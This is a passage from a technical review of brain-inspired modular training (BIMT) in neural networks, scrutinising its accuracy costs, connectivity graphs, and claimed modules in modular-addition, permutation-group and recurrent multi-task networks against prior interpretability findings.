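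In the main text, Liu and colleagues report that most weights in the middle layer are negative and most in the last layer are positive. They call this "pattern mismatching" because the network raises the score for an 8, for example, when certain patterns are absent. Their appendix first repeats this description, then reverses it, with mostly positive weights in the middle layer and mostly negative ones in the last. The interpretation mostly holds either way, because a pattern's presence lowers the score when one of the two weights is negative and the other is positive. The signs are roughly balanced before training, and Liu and colleagues don't know why the imbalance develops or whether it would appear with other datasets and architectures.

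Finally, the swaps placed the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other. Liu and colleagues say this is probably because the digits look alike. Placing neurons that use the same inputs close together can shorten their wiring, but this result is weak evidence for that explanation. If the ten outputs are in a row, any given pair is adjacent in one out of five orderings. Other pairs of digits also look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8, and finding any of them side by side would have seemed meaningful too.

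### The cost in accuracy

For each task, the preprint reported one result with BIMT and one without. After a reviewer asked whether these came from a single trial, Liu and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and added a comparison with plain L1. The table gives the means and standard deviations, with losses in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
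| Formula (a), independence | loss | 520 ± 100 | 790 ± 80 | 740 ± 100 |
| Formula (b), feature sharing | loss | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.5 |
| Formula (c), compositionality | loss | 12 ± 5 | 18 ± 4 | 130 ± 30 |
| Two moons | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| In-context regression | loss | 7.8 ± 1.8 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 18 ± 4 |
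| Handwritten digits | accuracy | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 98.4 ± 0.3% | 98.2 ± 0.3% |

On formulas (b) and (c), BIMT's loss is about seven times that of plain L1, a gap far larger than the spread between seeds. BIMT's typical error (the square root of its loss) is still small, at about 0.009 for (b) and 0.036 for (c), where the correct answers run from 0 to 2.8. On formula (a), BIMT does slightly better than L1, but the difference is within the spread between seeds.

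For handwritten digits, accuracy falls from 98.5% without a penalty to 98.2% with BIMT. That drop is about as large as the standard deviations, so five runs are too few to measure it precisely. Nainani later retrained this network to compare the circuits inside it, not its overall accuracy.

Three of the tasks show no loss in performance, since every method reaches 100% accuracy. However, accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right, so a network can become less confident without becoming less accurate.

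Some extra loss is to be expected, because BIMT adds a penalty for length, presumably on top of the L1 baseline's penalty. In their reply to the reviewers, Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the drop in performance comes from sparsity or modularity, because BIMT encourages both.

### What a connectivity graph leaves out

*Symbolic Regreesion?* claims that a reader can understand a network's structure immediately on seeing its connectivity graph. How far that holds depends on how Liu and colleagues draw the graphs. They make each line's thickness proportional to the size of its weight divided by the largest absolute weight in the layer. Blue lines are positive weights and red lines are negative. They draw every connection, however small, and acknowledge that the graphs look sparse because very thin lines are invisible to the eye.

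Line thickness can't be compared between layers, because each weight is divided by the largest weight in its layer. If the largest weight is 5 in one layer and 0.05 in the next, both are drawn at full thickness, but a weight of 0.05 in the first layer is drawn 1% as thick and is practically invisible.

Many thin lines can also have a large combined effect. In the digit network, each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming connections, one per pixel. If each connection were 1% as thick as the thickest line and all carried equal signals of the same sign, their combined effect would be nearly eight times that of the thickest line alone. This is an extreme case, because real signals vary and partly cancel, but the drawing doesn't rule it out.

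Even a connection drawn as a thick line may matter little, because its effect depends on the signal as well as the weight. A weight of 2 on a signal of 0.01 contributes 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 on a signal of 3 contributes 0.3. *Neural network relief* (2021) therefore prunes connections by scoring them on the average size of weight times signal instead of weight alone. *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) identifies settings in which weights become more important while getting smaller. In those settings, pruning by size fails badly, and a graph that shows only size would be equally misleading.

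Removing weights is a more reliable test, but the two-moon experiment shows only that the visible weights are necessary. To show that they are sufficient, one would have to remove all the invisible weights and check that the network still works.

The printed expressions for formula (a) contain only the visible weights, so they allow a rough version of that check. Combined, they have a mean squared error of about 0.013, compared with 0.0074 for the full network. Rounding the weights to two decimals may account for part of the difference. The visible circuit therefore seems to perform most of the network's computation, and the graph is a fair summary of this network.

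The digit network is harder to check because it has many more connections and no short formula to test. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit it, which is to rank all the weights by size, divide the ranking into intervals, and measure how much of the accuracy each interval accounts for. Liu and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind, removing all weights below a varying threshold, but only on a toy regression problem.

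The digit graph is also the hardest to read. One reviewer said that interpretation was already becoming difficult at this size, and Liu and colleagues agree that drawing the graph is useful only for small networks. Each graph shows a single run, while the accuracy figures are averages of five. Liu and colleagues say the graphs can change considerably with the random seed, although the overall structure tends to be similar.

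## Do the networks for modular addition and permutations match the algorithms found by reverse engineering?

For modular addition and the composition of permutations, researchers had already reverse engineered ordinarily trained networks and described the algorithms they found. The BIMT graphs for these two tasks can therefore be compared with an independent answer, which wasn't available for the digit classifier. For addition, the BIMT network mostly matches the earlier findings, although the "voting" that Liu and colleagues infer from it can't work the way the word suggests. For permutations, the structure is real, but it fits a different account from the one they cite.

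### Addition on a circle of 59 numbers

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 is 11 past a full turn. Liu and colleagues trained on 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 ordered pairs of inputs and tested on the rest.

The network receives each number as a label with 32 trainable coordinates (its embedding), which start out random and so don't encode the number's size. It joins the two embeddings and passes the 64 values through two hidden layers to 59 outputs, one per possible answer. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes that in a similar task, the test set contains only new combinations of familiar elements, so a network can generalise only by learning the rule.

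After training with BIMT, the connectivity graph looks like a tree with three roots, A, B and C. Each root is a small group of embedding coordinates. When Liu and colleagues plotted the 59 numbers using A's two coordinates, the points formed a circle. B's two coordinates gave another circle, and C's three gave a shape like a bow tie. So only seven of the 32 coordinates appear to be used.

Earlier studies also found rings, but only by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Here each ring lies along the network's own coordinates. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the embeddings also get an L1 penalty, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. The absolute values of the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1 add up to 4/π ≈ 1.27 on average if the circle uses only two coordinates. If the same circle were tilted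 at random across all 32 coordinates, the average would be about 4.5, making the penalty roughly 3.5 times as large. This calculation doesn't involve connection length, so a plain L1 penalty would probably line up the rings too.

### Two ways to add angles

Circles are what the known algorithm needs. Neel Nanda and colleagues described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for addition mod 113. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, restate it as a special case of a more general method. For numbers mod 59, it runs as follows:

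1. Choose a frequency k and turn each number into an angle, with ω = 2πk/59. The embedding of a holds cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. Combine the two points to get the angle of the sum, using identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. Give every candidate answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
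4. Do this for several frequencies and add the scores.

Step 2 multiplies two signals, which neurons don't do directly. But they can approximate squares with a bent activation function, as in the formula networks, and squares are enough because xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, among them Liu and Tegmark, described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They call the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza. The pizza avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint's horizontal coordinate is

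$$\frac{\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

and the vertical coordinate has the same form, with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum. Identifying the line, like a cut through a pizza, identifies the answer.

The weakness of the pizza algorithm is the first factor, which depends on a − b. If the two points are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the line is hard to make out. Two points are never exactly opposite because 59 is odd, but the signal shrinks to 2.7% of its full size in the worst case and falls below half for about a third of all pairs. The algorithm therefore needs a second frequency, for which different pairs are almost opposite.

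The circles in A and B fit both the clock and pizza algorithms, since both start with points on a circle. We can't tell from the graph which algorithm the network uses, but the errors after removing a module might show it. They should depend on the distance between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Liu and colleagues don't report how the errors vary with this distance.

The bow tie does not fit the simple form of either algorithm. A single frequency traces a circle or an ellipse (or a straight line, if the ellipse is completely flattened), however many coordinates it uses, and an ellipse never crosses itself. A figure of eight like the bow tie needs at least two frequencies, such as cos t in one coordinate and sin 2t in another. Root C must therefore mix frequencies, but it is an open question how the rest of the network uses the mixture.

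### Three modules, but not three votes

Liu and colleagues next removed one root at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C, whereas guessing would give 1.7%. They take these drops to mean that the modules cooperate in a way similar to majority voting for error correction. The percentages presumably include training pairs, because they correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 3,481 but not out of the roughly 696 test pairs.

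The three modules can't be casting separate votes in an ordinary majority vote, unless removing one also corrupts the others. If each module knew the answer, removing one would do no harm. Less reliable modules could still give the right answer on every pair of inputs, but only if at least two of them were right for each pair. If exactly two were right, the answer would survive the removal of the third, and if all three were right, it would survive any removal. Every pair would therefore survive at least one of the three removals, so the three accuracies would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 78.25%.

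The trigonometric algorithm offers a better explanation, because its modules contribute scores for all 59 candidates. With the single frequency k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores cos(2π/59), a difference of only 0.006. Because 59 is prime, changing k rearranges the numbers around the circle but keeps the same spacing, so the highest-scoring wrong answer is always 0.006 below the right one.

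Adding frequencies helps because the wrong answer that scores closest to the right one differs between frequencies. The table uses frequencies 1, 8 and 13 as an illustration, since Liu and colleagues don't report which ones their network learned. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The last column is half the margin, which is the largest error every score could have without a wrong answer overtaking the right one.

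| Frequencies | Closest rivals | Margin | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 away | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 1 and 8 | 7 away | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 13 | 5 away | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 8 and 13 | 14 away | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 1, 8 and 13 | 1 away | 1.16 | 0.58 |

For example, an answer that is off by 1 loses 0.006 at frequency 1, 0.341 at frequency 8 and 0.815 at frequency 13, or 1.16 in total. An answer that is off by 7 loses more at frequency 1 (0.265) but only 0.051 at frequency 8, so it is the wrong answer that loses the least when frequency 13 is missing.

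Even so, with exact cosines the right answer would still score highest after one or two removals. The collapse in accuracy makes sense only if the scores contain errors, which is plausible because the network only approximates the products and the penalty shrinks its weights. Errors of 0.3 would not change which answer scores highest with all three frequencies, but often would with two. The removal may also disturb the remaining modules, because the branches of the tree meet in later layers.

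The size of the drop is also about right. With only frequencies 1 and 8, six wrong answers (those 1, 7 or 8 away on either side) score within 0.5 of the right one. A network that couldn't tell these seven candidates apart would be right one time in seven, or 14%. The three observed accuracies correspond to choosing at random among roughly seven, three and three candidates. This is only a consistency check, but it leads to a testable prediction that after a knock-out, the wrong answers should lie at a few fixed distances from the right one, determined by the remaining frequencies.

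The same arithmetic suggests why a penalised network would learn more than one frequency. To make the right answer about 150 times as likely as its closest rival, the network must give it a final score 5 higher. With one frequency, the network would have to multiply its cosine by about 880, while with three it would have to multiply each cosine by only about four. BIMT penalises both large weights and extra modules, so three frequencies may be a compromise.

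Later work also uses the word "voting", for something closer to this addition of scores. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that add mod 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11. A single neuron's signal is noisy, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases (starting angles), so much of their noise cancels when the network adds them up. He and colleagues call this majority voting. When all frequencies are equally strong, the result is what they call a flawed indicator, which is highest for the right answer but not equally low for all the others. If the neurons square their inputs, each frequency adds (1 + cos(ω(a − b)))cos(ω(a + b − c)) to the score of candidate c. For two different numbers a and b mod 59, the contributions from the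 29 frequencies add up to 28.5 for the right answer, 13.75 for the wrong answers 2a and 2b, and −1 for every other candidate.

Liu and colleagues were therefore right that the modules work together and that this guards against errors. But each module contributes part of the evidence for every answer, so removing one is a poor way to delete a single capability without harming the others.

### Nine neurons for 24 permutations

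The second task uses S₄, the group of all 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must predict the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. There are 576 possible pairs, and Liu and colleagues trained the network as they did for addition.

A group representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The simplest nontrivial representation of S₄, called the sign, uses 1×1 matrices. It assigns +1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps of two objects and −1 to those made from an odd number. The sign can't identify a permutation because it has only two values. A representation is faithful if every element gets a different matrix. S₄ has a faithful representation with 3×3 matrices. If the corners of a tetrahedron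 are labeled 1 to 4, each permutation of the corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection, which a 3×3 matrix describes.

An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. S₄ has five: the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element; the sign; one with 2×2 matrices; and two with 3×3 matrices, the second of which describes the rotations of a cube. Together they have 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 24 matrix entries, as many as the group has elements.

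After training, nine embedding neurons were active. Liu and colleagues say that this agrees exactly with representation theory, because a 3×3 matrix has nine entries. But their own results undermine the match, because one of the nine, neuron 22, is the sign of the permutation. As a function on the 24 permutations, the sign is orthogonal to all nine entries of the tetrahedral matrices, so no linear combination of those entries can produce it. That leaves only eight neurons to hold nine independent entries.

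In an appendix to the preprint, Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the embedding is a linear transformation of the tetrahedral matrices. Let Eᵢ be the nine embedding values of permutation i, and Tᵢ its 3×3 matrix. They looked for a 3×3 matrix A and a 9×9 matrix V that minimise

$$L = \frac{\sum_i \left|E_i - V\,\mathrm{vec}(A\,T_i A^{-1})\right|^2}{\sum_i |E_i|^2}$$

where vec lists the nine entries of a matrix in a column. A perfect fit would give zero. The best they could find was 0.56, and 100 random starting points all led to the same value.

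The agreement among the 100 starts is expected, because the fit reduces to ordinary linear regression, which has a single minimum value. Multiplying by A and its inverse is a linear operation on the nine entries, so V can absorb it and A adds nothing. The fit still shows that the tetrahedral representation cannot account for 56% of the embedding's squared size.

The bad fit shows only that the embedding uses representations other than the tetrahedral one. It doesn't show that there must be some non-linearity, as Liu and colleagues conclude, because any function on the 24 permutations is a linear combination of the 24 entries of the five irreducible representations. The sign neuron is one example of a neuron that uses another representation. Another is neuron 14, which is +1 on one set of four permutations, −1 on another set of four and about zero elsewhere. Multiplying by a certain permutation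 that cycles all four objects takes each set to itself, so the neuron's value doesn't change. In the tetrahedral representation, that permutation is a quarter turn combined with a reflection, which leaves no direction in space fixed, so the neuron can't have any tetrahedral component. It can have a component in the representation given by the rotations of the cube, because a quarter turn of a cube leaves its axis fixed, but Liu and colleagues report a fit only for the tetrahedron.

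They come close to this explanation when they conjecture that the network combines several representations to make its embedding sparser. By their entropy-based measure, the embedding has about 80 effective entries out of 216, while the three versions of the tetrahedral representation they tried have between 108 and 153. An L1 penalty favours embeddings with fewer effective entries.

### Representations, cosets or both?

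The representation account that Liu and colleagues cite comes from Chughtai and colleagues, who trained ordinary networks on several groups. Their main example was S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. In their account, the embeddings turn inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden neurons multiply these to get ρ(ab), and the score for each output c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, and if the representation is faithful, that happens only when c = ab. For addition, the trace is 2cos(ω(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is the same procedure with rotations of a circle.

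For permutations, however, one representation is enough. The tetrahedral trace is 3 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other, a margin of 2. For addition, the corresponding margin is about 0.011 because the answers are close together on the circle. This closeness is why addition needs to pool several modules, so the need doesn't necessarily carry over to permutations.

Chughtai and colleagues supported their account with measurements and ablations. In the S₅ network, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons belonged to the standard representation (4×4 matrices), seven belonged to the sign representation, and two were always off. The traces of these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The embedding had 17 dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4×4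 matrices and one for the sign. The corresponding total for S₄ would be 9 + 1 = 10, so even by this analogy the count of nine isn't an exact match.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S₅ experiment and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a set of permutations that is closed under composition, such as the six permutations in S₄ that leave object 4 last. Its cosets are shifted copies of it that together make up the whole group. In this example there are four, one for each place object 4 can go. Stander and colleagues found that, for almost every hidden neuron, the contribution from each input was nearly constant within each coset of some subgroup.

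They explain how such neurons could compute the answer. The combined permutation moves an item from place 1 to place 5 if one permutation moves it from place 1 to some place j and the other moves it from j to place 5. One input to the neuron encodes the first permutation's j as a number, and the other encodes the second permutation's j as the negative of that number, so the two cancel if the places match. With five objects there are 25 pairs of a starting place and a final place, and neurons for all 25 are enough to identify any permutation. The standard activation function, ReLU, sets negative inputs to zero, so a neuron misses mismatches that give a negative sum, and other neurons must catch them. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which catches both positive and negative mismatches, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. The coset account predicts this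 and, they argue, the representation account does not. They also found no evidence that the embeddings store the matrices of any representation except the sign.

The BIMT network for S₄ seems to fit this second account much better. Liu and colleagues note that the active neurons other than the sign correspond to subgroups or cosets. They wrote this in May 2023, seven months before Stander and colleagues published. The sparse embedding had already partly revealed a structure that was missing from the leading account of the time, though Liu and colleagues interpreted it as support for that account.

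The two accounts are compatible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, noticed that the networks use a finite set of vectors that a representation's matrices rearrange. For S₄, they extracted the four corners of a tetrahedron from a network's weights. Suppose a neuron's value depends on where a permutation sends corner 4, measured along a fixed direction. The value is then a linear combination of the tetrahedral matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also the same for all permutations that send corner 4 to the same place, which form a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron has both properties exactly when it has this form.

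Their account doesn't specifically predict the number nine either. In their basic circuit, each input needs only the three coordinates of one transformed vector, so the circuit needs at most six embedding directions for S₄. A network can contain several such circuits with different vectors, so the total can vary.

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations more strictly. They turned each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy, and ran it on 100 networks trained on S₅. With the coset account alone, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for every network. With the combined account, it was nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest, many of which deviated visibly from the proposed circuit. A minimum of 0% doesn't disprove an explanation, because the program may be too conservative. But when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions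 on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results pointed the same way as the original ones, so those interventions are weak evidence for the coset account.

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues explained part of the pattern in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that, for any finite group, each neuron under idealised training almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. The neuron's weights then depend on that representation's matrix only through one pair of directions. Wu and colleagues found the same form, but the theorem doesn't require the directions to be corners of a finite set, as theirs were. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, a single hidden layer and training on the complete multiplication table. It doesn't cover an L1 or length penalty,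 so it doesn't establish what a BIMT network will do.

### How much depends on the starting weights

These results come from one trained network per task. For addition, Liu and colleagues also tested how the trained network depends on its initial weights by adding random noise to a fixed set of them. Even noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ considerably changed the connections from the second layer to the output, although the modules stayed mostly in the same positions. They suggest that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to a different network.

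BIMT's neuron swaps add another way for training runs to diverge. If two swaps are almost equally good, a tiny difference in the weights can determine which one is made, and that choice affects which connections survive later.

The work by He and colleagues on addition mod 23 may also explain why the modules are stable. They found that frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one with the best combination of initial size and phase wins. Noise of 10⁻⁶ would rarely change the winner, but a new random seed often would. Their analysis doesn't include BIMT's penalty or a second hidden layer, so this is only a plausible explanation.

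The BIMT graphs varied more with different seeds, but Liu and colleagues saw two regularities. A pattern of three first-layer neurons feeding one second-layer neuron recurred, and the number of modules was usually odd. They count the odd numbers as support for majority voting, but this is weak evidence, because odd counts would be in the majority about half the time even if odd and even were equally likely. An odd number of voters also has little advantage in a vote among 59 candidates, since three voters can choose three different answers, and adding up cosines works with any number of modules.

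Ordinary networks vary in a similar way. Over 50 seeds on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks usually learned the sign and the standard representation but sometimes learned others, and the number of representations also varied. They conclude that networks share a family of solutions, but which of them a network learns is somewhat arbitrary. A BIMT graph likewise shows only one of several possible solutions.

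Some of the variation is superficial. In their journal article, Liu and colleagues call for theory that would distinguish superficial differences from fundamental ones, and addition mod 59 gives a simple example of what this might involve. Multiplying all the frequencies by the same number only relabels the 59 inputs and outputs, so the set 1, 8, 13 has exactly the same margins as 2, 16, 26. There are 3,654 ways to choose three of the 29 frequencies, but only 126 if relabelled copies count as the same. Two networks that learned different frequencies might therefore be using the same solution.

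### What could someone read off the graph?

Someone who didn't know the algorithms could see from the graphs that the addition network has three separate roots, and that only a few embedding coordinates matter in either network. This narrows the search from 32 coordinates to seven or nine. BIMT also gets the highest Q scores on both tasks, though you can't tell from a high Q what a module computes.

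Liu and colleagues saw the circles only after plotting the embeddings, and they knew from earlier work to look for them. They had to remove modules to find that the modules depend on one another. In the permutation network, the number of active neurons was misleading on its own. They found the sign and the cosets by comparing each neuron's values with the structure of the group, which was possible because mathematicians had worked out that structure long before.

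Two short calculations on the trained networks would settle much of what is still unknown. A Fourier transform of each root's 59 values would give its frequencies and show what the bow tie contains. Projecting the nine permutation neurons onto all five irreducible representations would show which of them account for the missing 56%. Neither calculation requires a new training method. Researchers could also do both on an ordinary network, but they would first have to find the few directions that matter.

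## Do neurons with the same function end up close together in recurrent networks?

The networks for formulas, digits and permutations pass signals in one direction, from inputs to outputs. In *Growing Brains* (October 2023), Liu and colleagues test whether neurons that do the same job in a recurrent network end up next to each other, a question closer to the analogy with brains. They report that this happens with BIMT but not with a plain L1 penalty. The claim about BIMT is well supported, but the claim about L1 rests on a comparison that an L1 network could pass only by luck.

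### One hidden layer and twenty tasks

The hidden neurons of a recurrent network receive their own previous activity along with each new input, so the network can keep information over time. In *Growing Brains* the activity follows

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad o_t = V h_t + c$$

where x is the input, h the activity of the hidden neurons, o the output, and φ a fixed nonlinear function. U and V hold the input and output weights, and b and c are biases. The matrix W holds the connections among hidden neurons, 160,000 of them for a layer of 400.

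The network learns 20 tasks at once. Neuroscientists published the set in 2019 as simplified versions of experiments on animals, and *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) still uses it. Two rings of 16 input neurons can each indicate a direction, another input signals when to wait, and 20 rule inputs specify the task. The network answers by indicating a direction on an output ring. In one task it must respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in another in the opposite direction. In delayed versions it must remember the direction after the stimulus has gone, and in other tasks it must compare two stimuli.

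The 20 tasks are designed to share subtasks. Twelve include a delay, for instance, so a network could use one group of neurons as a memory for all twelve. Liu and colleagues consider the best solution to be a set of such groups, each specialised in one subtask and shared across tasks.

The surcharge for distance applies only to connections among hidden neurons. For a weight w between two of them a distance d apart, the total penalty is

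$$\lambda\,(1 + A\,d)\,|w|$$

with A = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁵ in the main experiment. On the 20-by-20 grid of hidden neurons, one step is 0.05 and opposite corners are 1.9 apart. (The printed formula for d divides by 20 once too often, which would make the longest distance 0.095. Liu and colleagues discuss connections of length 0.6, so this must be a misprint.) BIMT's usual swaps complete the method.

### Patches on the grid

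About 100 of the 400 neurons remained important after training, and they lay in the middle of the grid. Weights decreased quickly with distance, except for a second group of fairly strong connections with lengths around 0.6, or 12 steps. Liu and colleagues think these connections probably link different modules.

Liu and colleagues identified each neuron's function by its task variance, which measures how much its response depends on the stimulus in a given task. They ran the network on many stimuli from that task, calculated the variance of the neuron's activity across stimuli at each time step, and averaged over time. This gave each neuron 20 numbers, one per task. A clustering algorithm then grouped neurons with similar profiles, without using their positions. When they coloured the grid by functional cluster, the BIMT network showed patches of a single colour.

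They use two measures to check that the patches aren't an accident:

- **The fraction of isolated neurons.** A neuron is isolated if none of its eight neighbours on the grid belongs to its functional cluster.
- **The average size of the functional clusters.** "Size" must mean spatial extent here, because moving neurons around can't change how many belong to a cluster. The version for one-dimensional networks is more explicit and uses the variance of the neurons' positions within a cluster.

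Lower values mean tighter clusters on both measures. To get a baseline, Liu and colleagues randomly shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times and recomputed both measures. Suppose 100 neurons in ten equal clusters fill a 10-by-10 block. After a shuffle, a neuron away from the edge of the block would be isolated about 45% of the time, so real clustering could lower that share considerably.

The BIMT network fell well below the shuffled range on both measures, while the L1 network and the network without any penalty fell inside it. The placement in the BIMT network is therefore not random. The test doesn't measure how much the patches vary from one training run to the next, because it only shuffles a finished network.

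### Clusters without any circuits

One problem with the 20 tasks is that a network can learn them without any connections between different hidden neurons. *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (Khona, Chandra and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the study above, trained a network in which each hidden neuron connects only to itself. This network learned all 20 tasks faster than a fully connected network and performed equally well in the end.

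The tasks need memory and the addition of inputs, which a hidden neuron can provide through its connection to itself, without communicating with other hidden neurons. A neuron with a self-connection of weight w and a constant input b settles at b/(1 − w) if w is between 0 and 1. When w is near 0, the neuron follows its input and forgets it at once, while a neuron with w near 1 keeps its value and adds each new input to it. The trained self-connection weights fell into these two groups. Removing the neurons with small self-connections did not hurt performance, but removing those with large ones reduced performance on nearly every task to chance.

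But the disconnected neurons still formed 12 clusters by task variance. Khona and colleagues traced these clusters to the input weights, because neurons that receive similar signals from the rule inputs respond in similar sets of tasks. Functional clusters like these are therefore not evidence of circuits among the hidden neurons.

Input weights have no length, so they can't explain the patches in the BIMT network on their own. If the network had kept only self-connections, every arrangement would have had the same length penalty and the clusters would have stayed scattered. The patches must therefore come from connections between neurons of the same cluster. It is unclear whether these neurons connected because they share a subtask, or whether they respond in the same tasks because they happen to be connected and pass activity to each other.

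Results on harder tasks, in the appendix of *Growing Brains*, partly address this worry. Khona and colleagues added 64 tasks to the original 20. In 24 of them, the network must shift its response by an amount that depends on the delay's length, and in 40 it must produce a direction that drifts over time. Self-connected neurons never got above 50% on the larger set, even in pools about six times as big as the original tasks require. Liu and colleagues trained a BIMT network on all 84 tasks, with the hidden neurons in a line instead of a grid, and both measures again fell outside the shuffled range. The larger set requires at least some communication between neurons, so this result is the better evidence for anatomical modules.

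### Was BIMT more efficient?

According to the abstract, BIMT outperforms L1 by "optimally balancing task performance and network sparsity". Only one of the three experiments supports this. The comparison is between the lowest errors each method reaches at a given level of sparsity.

| Network | Tasks | BIMT against L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 20 | better |
| Line | 20 | similar |
| Line | 84 | similar |

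Even in the favourable result, only one of the two measures of sparsity is clear evidence for BIMT. For the grid, Liu and colleagues measured the number of active neurons and the total length of the active connections. BIMT's advantage in the number of active neurons is real, because that number doesn't depend on where the neurons sit. But total length depends heavily on position. Two neurons at random places on the grid are about 0.67 apart on average, and packing 100 active neurons into a 10-by-10 block, in random order, would reduce this to about 0.33. Rearranging an L1 network's neurons could therefore halve its total connection length without changing any weights, and Liu and colleagues don't mention trying this.

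The results still support a more modest claim, that on the line BIMT produced anatomical modules with no apparent increase in error or loss of sparsity compared with L1. BIMT did better here than on two of the three formulas, where it fitted clearly worse than L1.

### The missing comparison

The same problem affects the main result. An L1 network's loss doesn't depend on position, so training leaves each neuron where it started, and the random placement was predictable without the experiment. Even an L1 network made of ten separate circuits, one for each function, would have its neurons scattered over the grid and score in the middle of the shuffled range. The test therefore can't distinguish it from a network with no separate circuits.

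A fairer test would take the finished L1 network, apply BIMT's swaps until no exchange shortens the wiring, and only then compute the two measures. This amounts to the L1 + Swap regime that Nainani also used, with the swaps saved for the end. *Growing Brains* doesn't include it, and the result could go three ways:

- The functional clusters in the L1 network become as compact as those in the BIMT network. Sparsity alone would then have connected neurons by function, and the length penalty would have added nothing that a tidier drawing could not.
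- The clusters stay within the shuffled range. The L1 network would then have functional clusters that its wiring doesn't follow, and Liu and colleagues could rightly credit BIMT with changing the wiring itself.
- The clusters become more compact than chance but less so than with BIMT. The length penalty would then have strengthened a tendency that L1 networks already have.

The second result would need a further check, because swaps can get stuck. One could scramble the neurons' positions in a trained BIMT network and see whether the same procedure restores the patches. If it doesn't, the procedure is too weak, and its failure on an L1 network would mean little.

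One can also test whether wiring follows function without using a layout. For any trained network, one can add up the absolute weights between hidden neurons in the same functional cluster and divide by the total over all pairs of hidden neurons. With ten clusters of ten neurons, randomly assigned labels would give a share of about 9%. If the share in an L1 network is far higher, its wiring follows function, wherever the neurons sit. This test needs only the weights and cluster labels, which Liu and colleagues already had.

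The limited evidence points to the third result. It comes from L1 baselines in studies of spatially embedded recurrent networks, most recently *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026). This parallel line of work usually penalises both distance and communicability (how readily signals spread between two neurons over all routes). *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024) found that Newman's Q rose during training in L1 networks too, though it rose further in the spatial ones. So the wiring of an L1 network has some modular structure, although Q doesn't measure whether its groups match functions.

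*KAN 2.0* comes closest to the missing test by applying swaps to networks after training. On a task where each output depends on its own subset of the inputs, the swaps revealed the modules of an ordinary multilayer perceptron. On hierarchical majority voting, which combines smaller votes into larger ones, the perceptron's overall structure remained unclear with or without swaps. The first result shows that swapping after training can be enough to reveal modules. But the 20 cognitive tasks share subtasks and don't separate as neatly as the first task, so neither result establishes what swapping after training would do in a network trained on them.

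### Does modular wiring bring specialised function?

*Growing Brains* first identifies functional clusters and then checks where their neurons are. Many studies instead find modules in the wiring and infer function from them, which is much less reliable.

Béna and Goodman tested it with two recurrent modules of 25 neurons. Each module saw one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. A tidy solution exists, in which each module recognises its own digit and sends the other a single bit, odd or even. All connections within the modules were present, and the experimenters chose the fraction p of possible connections between them. For this design,

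$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

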